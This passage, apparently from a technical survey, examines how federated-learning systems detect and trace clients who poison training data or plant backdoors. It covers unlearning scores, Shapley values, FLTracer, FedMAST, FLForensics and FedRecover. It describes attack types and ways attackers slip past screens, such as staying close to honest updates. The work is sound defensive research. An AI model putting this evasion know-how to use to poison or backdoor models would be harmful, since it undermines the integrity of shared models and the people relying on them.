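Attacks without a trigger need a longer version of the formula because honest examples can resemble the event. Suppose the training data contain 100 examples like the event, 60 poisoned with the wrong label and 40 clean, so the wrong label has probability 0.60. Unlearning a malicious owner with 15 of the poisoned examples lowers this probability to 0.465. Unlearning an honest owner with 10 of the clean examples raises it to 0.61, because the uniform label gives the wrong class a tenth of these examples' weight. Honest owners therefore get slightly negative scores, which makes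 them easier to tell apart from the poisoner.

Real networks don't follow the formula closely. It predicts a loss of at most 2.30 after all the backdoor poison has been unlearned, but Shan and colleagues measured 6.91, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001. Uncertainty about triggered pictures can't alone explain this result. The network may have relied on what it had learned about the true class from clean pictures. The formula also ignores any damage that unlearning does to the model's ordinary abilities. If an attack depends on those abilities, for instance because the wrong label varies with the true class, unlearning an honest owner's data may also weaken the attack.

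### When two owners hold the same poison

Rose and colleagues prove that making unlearning more like full retraining can make the score useless, even though this would seem a natural way to improve it.

The theorem concerns two data distributions, one clean and one poisoned. Let Θc be the set of models with the lowest possible loss on the clean data, and Θp the set with the lowest possible loss on the poisoned data. If the sets overlap, then the models with the lowest possible loss on any mixture containing some of each kind of data are exactly those in both Θc and Θp.

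The loss on a mixture is a weighted sum of the clean loss and the poisoned loss. A model in both sets minimizes each loss, so no model has a lower total. A model outside one of the sets has a higher loss on that part and can't offset it with a lower loss on the other. This holds for any nonzero weights.

Suppose eight of ten owners hold the same clean dataset and two hold the same poisoned one. Removing one malicious owner reduces the poison's weight from 1/5 to 1/9 but leaves the set of best models unchanged, so the retrained model can make the same error with the same confidence. Both malicious owners then score zero, like the eight honest ones, because removing either one alone does not prevent the error. The outcome changes only when both are removed, which reduces the poison's weight to zero.

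This case also fills the gap in Shan and colleagues' inequality. The clean share has grown from 8/10 to 8/9, while the loss on poisoned data has stayed the same. Under full retraining, their rule would discard one copy of the poison as innocent. In practice, clustering prevents this when it puts all the copies in the same group.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions about training:

- One model must be able to fit both kinds of data. This is plausible for a backdoor, because a large enough network can use the trigger to tell poisoned inputs from clean ones. It fails when clean and poisoned examples give different labels to the same inputs, as in many subpopulation attacks. The model then has to compromise, and removing one poisoner shifts the compromise.
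- Training must reach the lowest possible loss. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, and a model that sees half as much poison may learn the attack less well.
- The remaining poison must be enough to define the attack. The theorem treats each dataset as a complete distribution, but real attacks need a critical mass of examples. If two owners together only just reach it, the error disappears when either one leaves, and full retraining identifies both.

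Full retraining is therefore weakest against attackers who can afford more poison than they need.

Approximate unlearning does better here because it doesn't fully reproduce the effect of retraining. Under the mixture formula, unlearning one of two equal poisoners raises the loss of a confident backdoor from 0.001 to 0.60, while full retraining would leave it at 0.001 under the theorem's assumptions. Unlearning trains the model against one owner's examples, which also makes it less confident on the other owner's identical poison. Rose and colleagues found that this advantage has limits, and Camel became less accurate as attackers spread their poison over more owners.

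### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It is also a principled way to divide blame between the two owners. Let v(S) be 1 if a model trained on the data of group S makes the error and 0 if it doesn't. If the owners join the training one at a time, an owner's Shapley value is the average change in v when that owner joins, taken over all possible orders.

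If A and B hold the same poison and either copy is enough, whichever of them joins first changes v from 0 to 1 and the other changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2, and the honest owners have 0. If the attack needs both copies, whichever of them joins second changes v from 0 to 1, and the values are again 1/2 each. Full retraining would score A and B 0 each in the first case and 1 each in the second.

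Honest owners get some of the blame when the attack also depends on their data. Suppose the error needs one poisoner and ordinary pictures from at least one of nine honest owners. The poisoner's value is 9/10, and each honest owner's is 1/90. With only one honest owner, both values would be 1/2, so the auditor could not tell the two owners apart. A poisoner's value also shrinks as accomplices join. If four owners have the same poison, each has a value of 1/4, and an auditor who flags only values above 0.3 would miss all four.

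The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs v for every group, so it takes as many training runs as a brute-force search for the culprits, more than a million for twenty owners. For large federations, sampling random orders takes fewer runs. With 100 owners, 100 sampled orders would estimate a value of 1/2 with a standard error of 0.05, but could still take about 9,900 training runs. A single run under secure computation can take weeks. An auditor could unlearn groups from one trained model instead of retraining, but the accuracy of the values would then depend on how well the unlearning works.

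### Does approximate unlearning remove poison?

Pawelczyk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. They poisoned an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters, then applied eight approximate unlearning methods. None of the methods matched full retraining against every attack, even though each received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to a tenth of the original training computation.

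How well unlearning worked depended heavily on the attack. In the image model, 750 poisoned images meant to cause general damage reduced accuracy to 81.7%. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but typically failed to remove attacks on particular images. Gradient ascent, which takes training steps in reverse on the poisoned examples, helped against those attacks in the image model but didn't help similarly in GPT-2. Against the general-damage attack, it left the image model guessing at random.

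To test unlearning methods, Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and kept a record of it. If a model retains no trace of the noise, the gradient of its loss with respect to the clean version of an example should be unrelated to the noise added to that example. After unlearning, the two were still related, even though most of the methods had passed a standard test for whether a model retains information about its training examples.

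Unlearning may fail to remove the effect of poisoned examples for two reasons. First, poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of random clean examples, so there is more to undo in a limited time. Second, they move the parameters in directions nearly perpendicular to the gradients of clean data, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple linear models, some of them built on a network's features, rather than from full networks.

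However, a score can work even if unlearning doesn't remove the poison. Unlearning a guilty owner's data only has to raise the event's loss more than unlearning an honest owner's data does. The "no knowledge" objective also trains directly on the suspect examples, which Pawelczyk and colleagues think is necessary for complete removal, though this objective was not one of the eight methods they tested. Their results are more worrying for thresholds, because if the same procedure removes most of one attack and little of another, a guilty owner's score depends on the type of attack, which the auditor doesn't know. Camel's task is also harder than theirs when several owners are malicious, because Camel unlearns only part of the poison at a time.

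Other studies found incomplete removal. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested methods for repairing deliberately swapped labels, such as "cat" and "truck", and none restored all the lost accuracy. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not when unlearning 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) could distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones even when no data was poisoned, because the unlearned models more often recognised slightly altered versions of the examples they were supposed to forget.

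A presentation in a 2023 course at Northeastern University raised the question of whether Poison Forensics unlearns the attack or only acts on the model's trigger detector. A network may become uncertain about triggered images most quickly by keeping the detector and changing its output to "unsure" whenever the detector activates. That would be enough for tracing, since the event's loss would rise, but part of the backdoor would remain in the model.

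Influence functions have improved since Shan and colleagues tried them, but the results are still mixed. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even an advanced version could not reliably trace one poisoned test example to the training data responsible. Li et al. (2026) had more success in *Delta-Influence* by altering the test example and looking for training examples whose influence collapsed as a result. Retraining without those examples effectively removed three kinds of attack on image models.

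An auditor could also use retraining to check the results of an audit based on unlearning scores. The auditor would use the scores to choose suspects and then retrain once without all of them, because if two suspects had contributed the same poison, removing only one might not remove the error. If the error persisted, a poisoner might still be among the remaining owners, or the error might have had another cause. If it disappeared, the suspects probably included a poisoner, but some of them could still be innocent.

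## Experiments on screening updates during training

A server that screens updates during training must decide which clients to trust before it changes the model. It works from the current round's updates and perhaps some older ones, with no misclassification to trace back to a client. Screening methods look for unusual clients, and they differ mainly in what they compare each client with. A flag therefore doesn't show that a client caused any particular error.

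### Four early screens

FoolsGold, from 2018, gives less weight to clients whose updates have a high cosine similarity to one another, because several clients run by one attacker with the same goal should send similar updates. This limits their influence but does not identify the attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, note that FoolsGold assumes honest clients have uneven data, which should keep their updates apart. However, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, found that FoolsGold performed worse with uneven data on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With FoolsGold in use, backdoors succeeded on an average of 26% of triggered images when the data were uneven, and on less than 1% when they were even. Their explanation is that honest updates can also align with one another on uneven data.

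FLTrust (2021) requires the server to hold a small clean dataset. The server trains on it each round and gives every client a trust score based on how well the client's update agrees with its own. This too only limits each client's influence. Jia and colleagues gave FLTrust 50 clean examples. On handwritten digits it cut a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 0.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 68% to 64%. On a two-class set of tweets the attack always succeeded, but the model's accuracy was 49% even without an attack, so it had probably learned to answer "negative" every time.

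FLAME (2022) groups updates by direction and keeps the main group. It then shortens unusually long updates and adds random noise to the result. The grouping step excludes particular clients, which in effect marks them as suspects for that round. The other two steps limit the effect of any poisoned updates that remain.

In FLDetector (2022), the server predicts each client's next update from that client's earlier ones and flags clients whose updates don't fit the prediction. Of these four methods, only FLDetector is designed to identify malicious clients. According to Zhang and colleagues, it assumes that all clients take part in every round and that honest clients' data never change.

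### Why FLDetector misses honestly trained poison

The prediction works because an honest client applies a fixed procedure to a fixed dataset. In an invented example with one parameter, an honest client's data average 3. The client sends a tenth of the difference between 3 and the current parameter, so as the parameter moves from 1 to 1.5 to 2, it sends 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A client that follows the same procedure with poisoned data averaging 8 sends 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, which is just as predictable. Jia and colleagues conclude that FLDetector "fundamentally cannot" detect clients who poison their data and then follow the protocol.

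They tested it against the edge attack, which uses mislabelled outliers, and two other attacks. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and the data were uneven. In the scaling attack, a client trains on its own data plus copies with a trigger added, then multiplies its update by a chosen factor. In "a little is enough", the attackers train on the same kind of poisoned data but calculate their updates by solving an optimisation problem. Each table cell gives the share of malicious clients caught, then the share of honest clients wrongly flagged.

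| Data | Scaling | A little is enough | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15% / 54% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 95% / 4% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 80% |
| Clothing images | 90% / 14% | 0% / 100% | 20% / 56% |
| Tweets | 0% / 98% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 90% |
| Fruit photographs | 13% / 44% | 0% / 91% | 75% / 28% |

In the CIFAR-10 scaling test, FLDetector flagged 43 honest clients and 3 malicious ones. Only 7% of the flagged clients were malicious, compared with 20% of all clients, so clients picked at random would have been more likely to be malicious.

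The scaling factor in these tests was 1, so the attackers trained on poisoned data and sent the resulting updates unscaled. The CIFAR-10 figures fit the explanation, but the figures for digits and clothing don't, because FLDetector caught nearly all of the same attackers there. "Fundamentally cannot" therefore seems too strong. Unscaled updates trained on poisoned data don't have to look inconsistent, but they sometimes do, perhaps because the client is learning two tasks at once.

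The results for the "a little is enough" attack are odder. The method misclassified every client, so it must have separated the two groups perfectly and then labeled the honest clients as malicious and the malicious ones as honest. The attackers' calculated updates were probably more consistent from round to round than honest updates, which depend on the random order of training examples.

### FLTracer: an account of the attack

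Zhang and colleagues also use a client's past, but mainly to clear honest clients whose data are unusual. Their system, FLTracer, examines four features of every update, and each is meant to reveal a different kind of attack:

- The signs of the entries reveal clients who reverse their updates.
- The rank of each entry among the round's clients reveals added noise, and updates that attackers scaled up or crafted.
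- The entries for the classification layer reveal training on wrong labels.
- The pattern of changes in the earlier layers, which extract features from the input, reveals most backdoors.

For the first three, the server reduces the feature to one number per client, along the direction in which the clients differ most, and flags any client more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. On a bell curve, 99.38% of values lie less than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so honest clients would rarely score higher. Zhang and colleagues misread this figure as the probability that a flagged client is malicious, which would be zero if no client were malicious.

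The server applies two tests to the fourth feature. The first compares clients within the round by measuring, for each layer, how well a client's pattern matches the median pattern. Backdoored models tend to match less well in deeper layers, but so do some honest models trained on very unusual data, so the server treats most clients that fail this test as only possibly backdoored.

The second test compares each candidate with its own history, using a method based on the Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to follow things that change over time, such as the position of an aircraft. The filter predicts the next state from the last one and compares the prediction with the new measurement. Here the state is a list d(t) with one number per layer, which measures how far the client's pattern in round t has moved from its average in some earlier rounds. The prediction is

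d̂(t) = F₁ · d(t−1) + F₂ · G(t−1) + H ∘ Ω + W,

where G is the corresponding list for the global model, Ω represents the client's dataset, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and W is a noise term. The server fits F₁, F₂, H, Ω and W separately for each client from three rounds of records. That is very little data, since with k layers F₁ and F₂ alone have 2k² entries. If d(t) − d̂(t) is unusually large or grows with depth, the server treats the candidate as malicious. It can re-estimate Ω every round to follow data that change slowly. Honest clients whose data change suddenly lose out, which Zhang and colleagues accept as a price worth paying.

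FLTracer also reports to the server when an attack began, its aim and type, and where in the model the attacker made changes. It dates the attack to the round in which a feature first looks abnormal. The feature that triggered the flag indicates the aim and type, and the abnormal layers indicate the location. FLTracer identified the type in 95% of wrong-label attacks, 84% of reversed updates, 80% of backdoors and 78% of crafted updates meant to cause general damage. The quality of these labels is limited by the list of known attacks they are based on.

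Over 57 combinations of attack, dataset and model with uneven data, FLTracer had an average true-positive rate of 96.9% and an average false-positive rate of 2.7%. It did worst on a wrong-label attack on CIFAR-10, where it caught 67.5% of the malicious updates and flagged 7.8% of the honest ones. The comparison with the past helped most against a stealthy backdoor whose training balances the attack against the ordinary task. Removing the comparison raised the false-positive rate for that attack on CIFAR-10 from 6.8% to 14.7%, but lowered the rate for a plain backdoor from 2.3% to 0.8%.

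These figures are limited because the backdoor attackers in the main tests behaved honestly until the model had converged, usually at round 200, which gave the filter a clean history and a sudden change to detect. For an attacker who starts in round 1, Zhang and colleagues have the server treat every candidate as malicious. This kept the backdoor's success rate to 14%, but it removes the step that protects honest clients with unusual data, and they don't report a false-positive rate for it.

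The other condition is that an attack was under way. With no attack, FLTracer flagged 8% of honest clients per round. Each of its four features alone had a false-positive rate of 1.7% to 3.3%, and these rates nearly add up because FLTracer flags a client if any one feature looks abnormal. The overall rate may be higher than under attack because, without an attack, the direction in which clients differ most reflects ordinary differences between honest clients.

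Each verdict applies to one round, and a flagged client can take part again in the next. This works for screening updates during training, but not for accusing clients of poisoning. The model's accuracy rose slightly without the flagged updates. However, with 10 of 100 clients taking part per round, a client appears about 20 times in 200 rounds. If the flags fell at random, 81% of honest clients would be flagged at least once.

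### Screens from 2026

A screen that rejects outliers must still accept some deviation, or the model could not learn. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that this leaves a gap in every such screen for attackers who stay close to the honest average. They gave an attacker full knowledge of the honest updates and the defence, and broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. They propose combining a screen with further training on a small clean dataset, which can remove weak backdoors. This protects the model but does not identify the attackers who got past the screen.

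Newer screens try to narrow the gap by looking in more specific places. FedSurrogate, the system of Abacha and colleagues, works in three stages:

1. The server finds the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most in direction. It clusters the clients on those layers alone and trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of them.
2. It scores how each client's parameters align with the average update and averages the scores over rounds. It uses them to remove outliers from the trusted cluster and to rescue suspects who were merely unusual.
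3. For clients it still considers malicious, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client. The repaired update counts at 0.3 of the normal weight, so a wrongly accused client keeps some influence.

The description of the second stage contradicts itself. High scores are supposed to indicate honesty, but the algorithm rescues clients with low scores.

With 20 clients, four of them malicious, FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of malicious updates and flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest ones, depending on the dataset and attack. The false-positive rate reached 16.4% on CIFAR-10 when attackers poisoned only the layers the backdoor needed. The rate also depends heavily on the threshold for clearing suspected clients. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 24.7% to 3.7% as Abacha and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, the value they adopted. The false-positive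 rates in their main CIFAR-10 results were higher, at 5.2% to 9.1%.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) observe in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* that attackers who suppress one sign of an attack often produce another. For example, an attacker can keep an update's overall size normal by concentrating the changes in a few late layers. Their system, FedMAST, therefore calculates 22 features of each update and applies three tests. It compares the client with the other clients in the round, looks for odd combinations of paired features, and compares the client with updates the server accepted earlier. The server normally rejects a client that fails at least two tests.

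A separate test measures whether a client's change to a layer lies mostly along one direction or spreads over many, and adds up small shifts in this balance over many rounds. It flagged 89% of the malicious updates in an attack that aligns each layer of the update with honest ones, while none of the other three tests flagged more than 2%. Without this test, detection fell from 99.7% to 29.6%.

Across six attacks, FedMAST accepted 0% to 7.7% of malicious updates and rejected 4.2% to 23.8% of honest ones. In these tests, the server started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without that record, it accepted the malicious updates of the first two rounds and rejected all 98 that followed. FedMAST needs stable client identifiers, and Subramanian and colleagues didn't test attackers who return under new identities.

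The 4.2% rate came from a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that most of this attack's advantage came from using more attackers, and that defences filtered split and complete triggers alike, despite the attack's reputation for stealth. In the FedMAST test, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious, so the low rate isn't good evidence about subtle attacks.

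### False positives on uneven data

The available comparisons on uneven data come from the designers of competing screens. The table gives the range of their results for backdoor attacks.

| Screen | Measured by | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Abacha and colleagues | 29–100% | 1–42% |
| FLAME | Zhang and colleagues | 29–91% | 20–34% |
| FLAME | Abacha and colleagues | about 100% | 31–32% |
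| FLAME | Subramanian and colleagues | 50–84% | 18–26% |
| FLTracer | Zhang and colleagues | 93–100% | 0–7% |
| FedSurrogate | Abacha and colleagues | 99–100% | 1–9% |
| FedMAST | Subramanian and colleagues | 92–100% | 4–24% |

The last three rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and settings differ. The FedSurrogate tests included all 20 clients in every round, while the other two methods' tests usually included 10 from a larger pool. The main FedMAST tests also used less uneven data than the rest. When Subramanian and colleagues made the data more uneven, FedMAST rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates under the attack with aligned layers.

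The share of attackers FLAME catches varies widely across the three comparisons that include it. The share of honest updates it rejects varies much less, from roughly a fifth to a third, and uneven data explain only a small part of these false positives. When Zhang and colleagues varied the data from one class per client to fully even, FLAME's true-positive rate rose from 20% to 96%, but its false-positive rate fell only from 32% to 27%. Most of the false positives probably occur because FLAME keeps little more than a majority of the clients. In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, it rejected about nine of 20 clients per round. Only four of the 20 were malicious, so at least five of the nine were honest.

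An average false-positive rate also does not show which honest clients are wrongly rejected most often. In the six main FedMAST tests, five of the clients' datasets accounted for a third of all wrong rejections, though they made up only 6.5% of honest appearances. In the most uneven test, the server rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the other honest clients 19% of the time. The mix of labels in those five clients' data was about as balanced as everyone else's, so the server could not have used it to predict these errors. Waiting for repeated flags before accusing anyone would not protect these clients, because they are flagged almost as regularly as an attacker.

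## Experiments on tracing clients with unevenly distributed data

Uneven data also makes tracing harder, because some honest clients push the model towards the same wrong label as the attacker. Suppose an attacker has trained a shared model to classify any picture with a trigger as a bird, and an honest client holds mostly bird photographs. Training on those photographs makes the model more likely to label any picture a bird, including triggered ones. The honest client's updates therefore lower the loss on the label "bird" for triggered pictures, just as the attacker's do. Jia and colleagues designed their tracing method, FLForensics, to distinguish the attacker from such "label-rich" honest clients.

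### Adding a second score

FLForensics gives each client two responsibility scores and compares them:

1. The server calculates the first score, s, from the event, with the formula given earlier.
2. It takes a second input that is not under attack, gives it the same label, and calculates a second score, s′, in the same way. The input can be random noise. A label-rich client's updates push even noise towards "bird", while the attacker's updates mostly affect pictures with the trigger.
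3. It divides each score by its range across all clients, so that neither score dominates, and clusters the clients on the two results. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are, and leaves isolated clients as outliers.
4. It sets aside every cluster whose average first score is zero or negative.
5. For each remaining cluster, it divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first. The threshold is the same ratio for all the remaining clusters together. The server accuses every cluster at or below the threshold, and applies the same threshold to each outlier.

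In an invented model with two parameters, raising the first makes any picture more likely to come out as "bird", and raising the second does so only for pictures with the trigger. The gradient of the loss on "bird" is (−1, −1) for a triggered truck and (−1, 0) for a noise image. With one saved round and a learning rate of 1, three clients might score as follows:

| Client | Update | s | s′ | s′/s |
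|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honest, mostly birds | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest, few birds | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 | −0.3 | not needed |

The first score can't separate the attacker from the client with mostly birds. If each client counts as its own cluster, the client with few birds drops out in step 4. The threshold is (0.2 + 1.0)/(1.0 + 1.0) = 0.6, so the server accuses the attacker and clears the other client.

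This threshold is an average of the clusters' ratios, weighted by their first scores, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. Once any cluster gets past step 4, FLForensics therefore flags at least one client as malicious, even if the event was an ordinary error. To address this, Jia and colleagues offer a separate check, which classifies the event as an ordinary error if every remaining cluster has a ratio between 0.2 and 5. The check correctly identified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

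Averaging can also miss attackers. If they form two clusters with ratios of 0.1 and 0.3, and no label-rich honest cluster remains, the threshold lies between the two ratios and the second cluster isn't flagged. The published rule for outliers doesn't check that the first score is positive. An honest outlier with s = −1 and s′ = 2 has a ratio of −2, so the rule would probably flag a client who had pushed the model away from the error.

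### What the theorems prove

Jia and colleagues prove two observations under certain assumptions:

- Attackers and label-rich honest clients have first scores at least as high as those of other honest clients.
- The gap s′ − s is no larger for an attacker than for an honest client.

Most of this comes directly from their definition of an attack. Let e be the event and e′ the second input with the target label. The definition requires that, for every attacker i, honest client j and saved round t,

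L(w(t) + g(i, t), e) ≤ L(w(t) + g(j, t), e) and L(w(t) + g(i, t), e′) ≥ L(w(t) + g(j, t), e′).

In other words, an attacker's update on its own must help the event at least as much as any honest update would, and help the second input no more than any honest update would. The other main assumption, local linearity, is that the straight-line approximation behind the scores is exact, so L(w + g, e) = L(w, e) + ⟨∇L(w, e), g⟩. Substituting this into the first inequality and cancelling L(w(t), e) leaves

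⟨∇L(w(t), e), g(i, t)⟩ ≤ ⟨∇L(w(t), e), g(j, t)⟩.

Multiplying by −α(t) and summing over rounds gives s(i) ≥ s(j). The same steps give s′(i) ≤ s′(j), and subtracting one inequality from the other gives the second observation. The claim about label-rich clients also assumes that their updates lower the event's loss at least as much as other honest updates do.

The definition therefore already contains the conclusion for each round, and linearity only translates it from losses into scores. The definition's first inequality covers every honest client, which also rules out the hardest version of the original problem, where a label-rich client has a higher first score than an attacker.

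Ordinary honest clients can violate the definition. In the example, the client with few birds pushes the noise image away from "bird", while the attacker pushes it slightly towards "bird", so the second inequality fails. FLForensics still gives the right answer, because the gap is −0.8 for the attacker and 0 for both honest clients. A more dangerous case is an honest client whose data resemble the event and carry the attacker's label. In one test of the edge attack, the malicious clients labelled unripe bananas as cucumbers. An honest client that did the same by mistake would also get a high first score and a low second one, and its updates would not show that the mislabelling was accidental.

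The step from gaps to ratios contains an error. Jia and colleagues state that if both first scores are positive, the attacker's ratio can't exceed the honest client's. This can fail when both second scores are negative. Suppose the attacker has s = 10 and s′ = −1, and an honest client has s = 1 and s′ = −0.5. These scores are consistent with the theorems. The ratios are −0.1 and −0.5, and the threshold is −1.5/11, or about −0.14. The rule flags the honest client and clears the attacker, although comparing the gaps, −11 and −1.5, would correctly identify the attacker.

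The theorems also don't quite cover the scores used in the experiments, where the server rescales every update to length 1. After rescaling, a short honest update can outscore a long malicious one that lowered the loss by more.

### Standard results

The main experiments used the same datasets, attacks and share of malicious clients (a fifth) as the FLDetector tests described earlier. There were 100 clients, or 40 for the fruit photographs, and the server saved every tenth round. For the image datasets, Jia and colleagues made the data uneven by dividing the clients into ten groups, one per class, and sending half of each class's images to the group for that class. About half of a typical client's images therefore belonged to one class.

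FLForensics identified every malicious client in 13 of the 15 tests. In the other two, both edge attacks, it identified 18 of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 7 of 8 on the fruit photographs. It wrongly flagged no honest clients in 12 tests and between 2.5% and 3.8% of them in the other three. The table compares it with three alternatives over all 15 tests.

| Method | Malicious clients caught, average (lowest) | Honest clients accused, average (highest) |
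|---|---|---|
| FLForensics | 98.5% (87.5%) | 0.6% (3.8%) |
| FLForensics with the first score only | 96.7% (50%) | 10.5% (15.6%) |
| Poison Forensics, adapted | 96.0% (50%) | 14.4% (37.5%) |
| GAS, adapted | 58.7% (0%) | 16.5% (41.3%) |

The second score mainly keeps honest clients from being flagged. On CIFAR-10, the version without it flagged 11% to 12.5% of them. In two of the three attacks it flagged ten honest clients, about the size of one class's group, which suggests that it flagged the whole label-rich group. The match may be partly coincidence, since it also flagged ten honest clients in two of the tests on tweets, which had no such groups. On clothing images, the first score alone gave perfect results against two attacks.

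The comparison favors Poison Forensics and GAS in one way, because both had access to the clients' training data. However, they detect poisoned examples, so Jia and colleagues had to add a rule that accuses any client whose share of flagged examples is even slightly above the overall share. GAS also needed a cutoff to turn its ranking into a list of flagged examples. Some of the errors may come from these additions rather than from the original scores.

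A test on centralized data, with no clients, gives better evidence against the older methods. When the attacker's target label was one of the larger classes in an unbalanced dataset, Poison Forensics wrongly flagged 18.9% of clean examples, compared with 0.8% for FLForensics. Many clean examples of the target label can evidently cause false alarms even without federated learning.

For each dataset, all these percentages come from auditing one randomly chosen misclassified input, so "no honest clients accused" describes a single audit. Another misclassified input from the same attack could give a different list of accused clients.

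### Harder settings

Further tests changed one condition at a time. They used the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 unless the table names another attack. The standard result for the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 was perfect.

| Change | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of clients malicious | 95% | 0% |
| 70% of each class's images in its own group | 85% | 0% |
| 10 checkpoints instead of 150 | 100% | 3.8% |
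| 10% of clients taking part per round | 100% | 0% |
| FLAME screening during training | 100% | 3.8% |
| FLAME screening, edge attack | 100% | 10% |
| Clean-label attack | 100% | 6.3% |

The client sampling result is less impressive than it looks because the server saved every round in that test. With a tenth of the clients taking part in each of 1,500 rounds, each client appears in about 150 saved rounds, as many as in the standard setting. If the server saved only every tenth round, each client would appear in about 15. The test with ten checkpoints suggests that tracing might still work in that case, but with more false accusations.

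Small groups of attackers remain largely untested. FLForensics required at least seven clients to form a cluster, and at least 10% of the clients were malicious in every test. For the fruit photographs, which had only eight malicious clients, Jia and colleagues entered every client's scores twice before clustering. They reason that attacks by fewer clients are ineffective, but a single client can succeed against plain averaging if it multiplies its update. In that case, FLForensics would depend on its rule for outliers.

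The way the experiments made data uneven probably also helped the clustering. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined the same procedure and found that clients within a group have almost interchangeable data. All clients also get nearly the same number of images, unlike in real federated datasets. Attacks did more damage under another common procedure, which varies both the size and the mix of each client's data. At the most uneven setting of each procedure, a model trained on clothing images with a standard robust averaging rule had 59% accuracy under attack, compared with 75% under the grouped procedure.

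Khan and colleagues' finding matters for FLForensics, although they did not test it. Ten interchangeable label-rich clients form a compact cluster that the server can clear as a whole. In a real federation, the share of target-label examples would probably vary gradually from client to client, leaving no clear gap between clusters. The tweets are the closest to real data in these experiments, and two of the three tests on them produced false accusations. Even in those tests, each client combined the tweets of about nine randomly chosen users, which evens out some of the differences between clients.

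Small models need modest storage. The CIFAR-10 record took 15 gigabytes for 150 checkpoints and 100 clients, or about one megabyte per update. Storage grows in proportion to model size, so a network with 11 million parameters would need about 660 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

FLForensics doesn't work for indiscriminate attacks. The second score needs an input that the attacker left alone, and an indiscriminate attack affects them all.

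### An independent test

The closest thing to an independent replication of FLForensics involves watermarks instead of poison. In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) ran the released FLForensics code to find which clients had trained a language model on watermarked text without permission. Three of the ten clients had done so. The watermark was either a hidden preference for certain words or a set of invented facts.

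The original FLForensics flagged no clients because HDBSCAN treated all ten as outliers, and the threshold cannot be calculated without a cluster. Three clients are probably too few for HDBSCAN to form one. With k-means instead of HDBSCAN, FLForensics found all the clients with invented facts, but only 33% to 56% of those with the word preference. It also wrongly flagged 19% to 24% of the other clients, even though the data were evenly distributed.

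Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the absence of adversarial patterns in the updates, but this doesn't explain why the modified version found every client with invented facts. For the word preference, they calculated the scores from ordinary text, so FLForensics had no real event to work from. Their test is therefore weak evidence about poisoning, but it shows that the original clustering can fail completely in a small federation, such as a consortium of ten hospitals.

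### Repairing the model

After tracing, the server can remove the accused clients and retrain the model from scratch. Jia and colleagues did this for the edge attack on CIFAR-10, where FLForensics had missed two of the 20 malicious clients. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and the model's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. They don't report how often an unpoisoned model makes the same errors, so it's unclear whether the two missed clients caused the remaining 5.6%. The attack was also weak even before retraining, and they report no retraining results for the backdoors that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

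Retraining requires every remaining client to repeat its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce this cost by having the server estimate most of the new updates from the old ones. The server starts again from a fresh model without the accused clients. In round t, it estimates client i's new update as

ĝ(i, t) = g(i, t) + H(i, t) · (ŵ(t) − w(t)),

where g(i, t) is the client's original update, w(t) the original model and ŵ(t) the repaired one. H(i, t) estimates how the client's update changes as the parameters change. Take the earlier one-parameter example, in which an honest client sends a tenth of the difference between 3 and the current parameter. It originally sent 0.10 when the parameter was 2, and its update falls by 0.1 for each unit the parameter rises. If the repaired model has a parameter of 1.4 in the same round, the estimate is 0.10 + (−0.1) × (1.4 − 2) =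 0.16, exactly what the client would have sent.

Real networks are not this regular, so errors build up. The server therefore asks clients for real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. On handwritten digits with 40 of 100 clients malicious, FedRecover cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. The repaired model was as accurate as a fully retrained one, and the clients did 88% less work. In tests with an indiscriminate attack, FedRecover usually matched full retraining even when the list of accused clients wrongly included half of the honest ones.

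Khan and colleagues had less success on harder tasks. After an indiscriminate attack, FedRecover left accuracy 11 percentage points below its original level on handwritten characters from real writers, and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, plain retraining with the same amount of client communication reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached 76%. They conclude that a server may not need FedRecover if it uses a training method that converges quickly. They also consider FedRecover unsuitable for large federations of phones, where each client takes part in only a few rounds.

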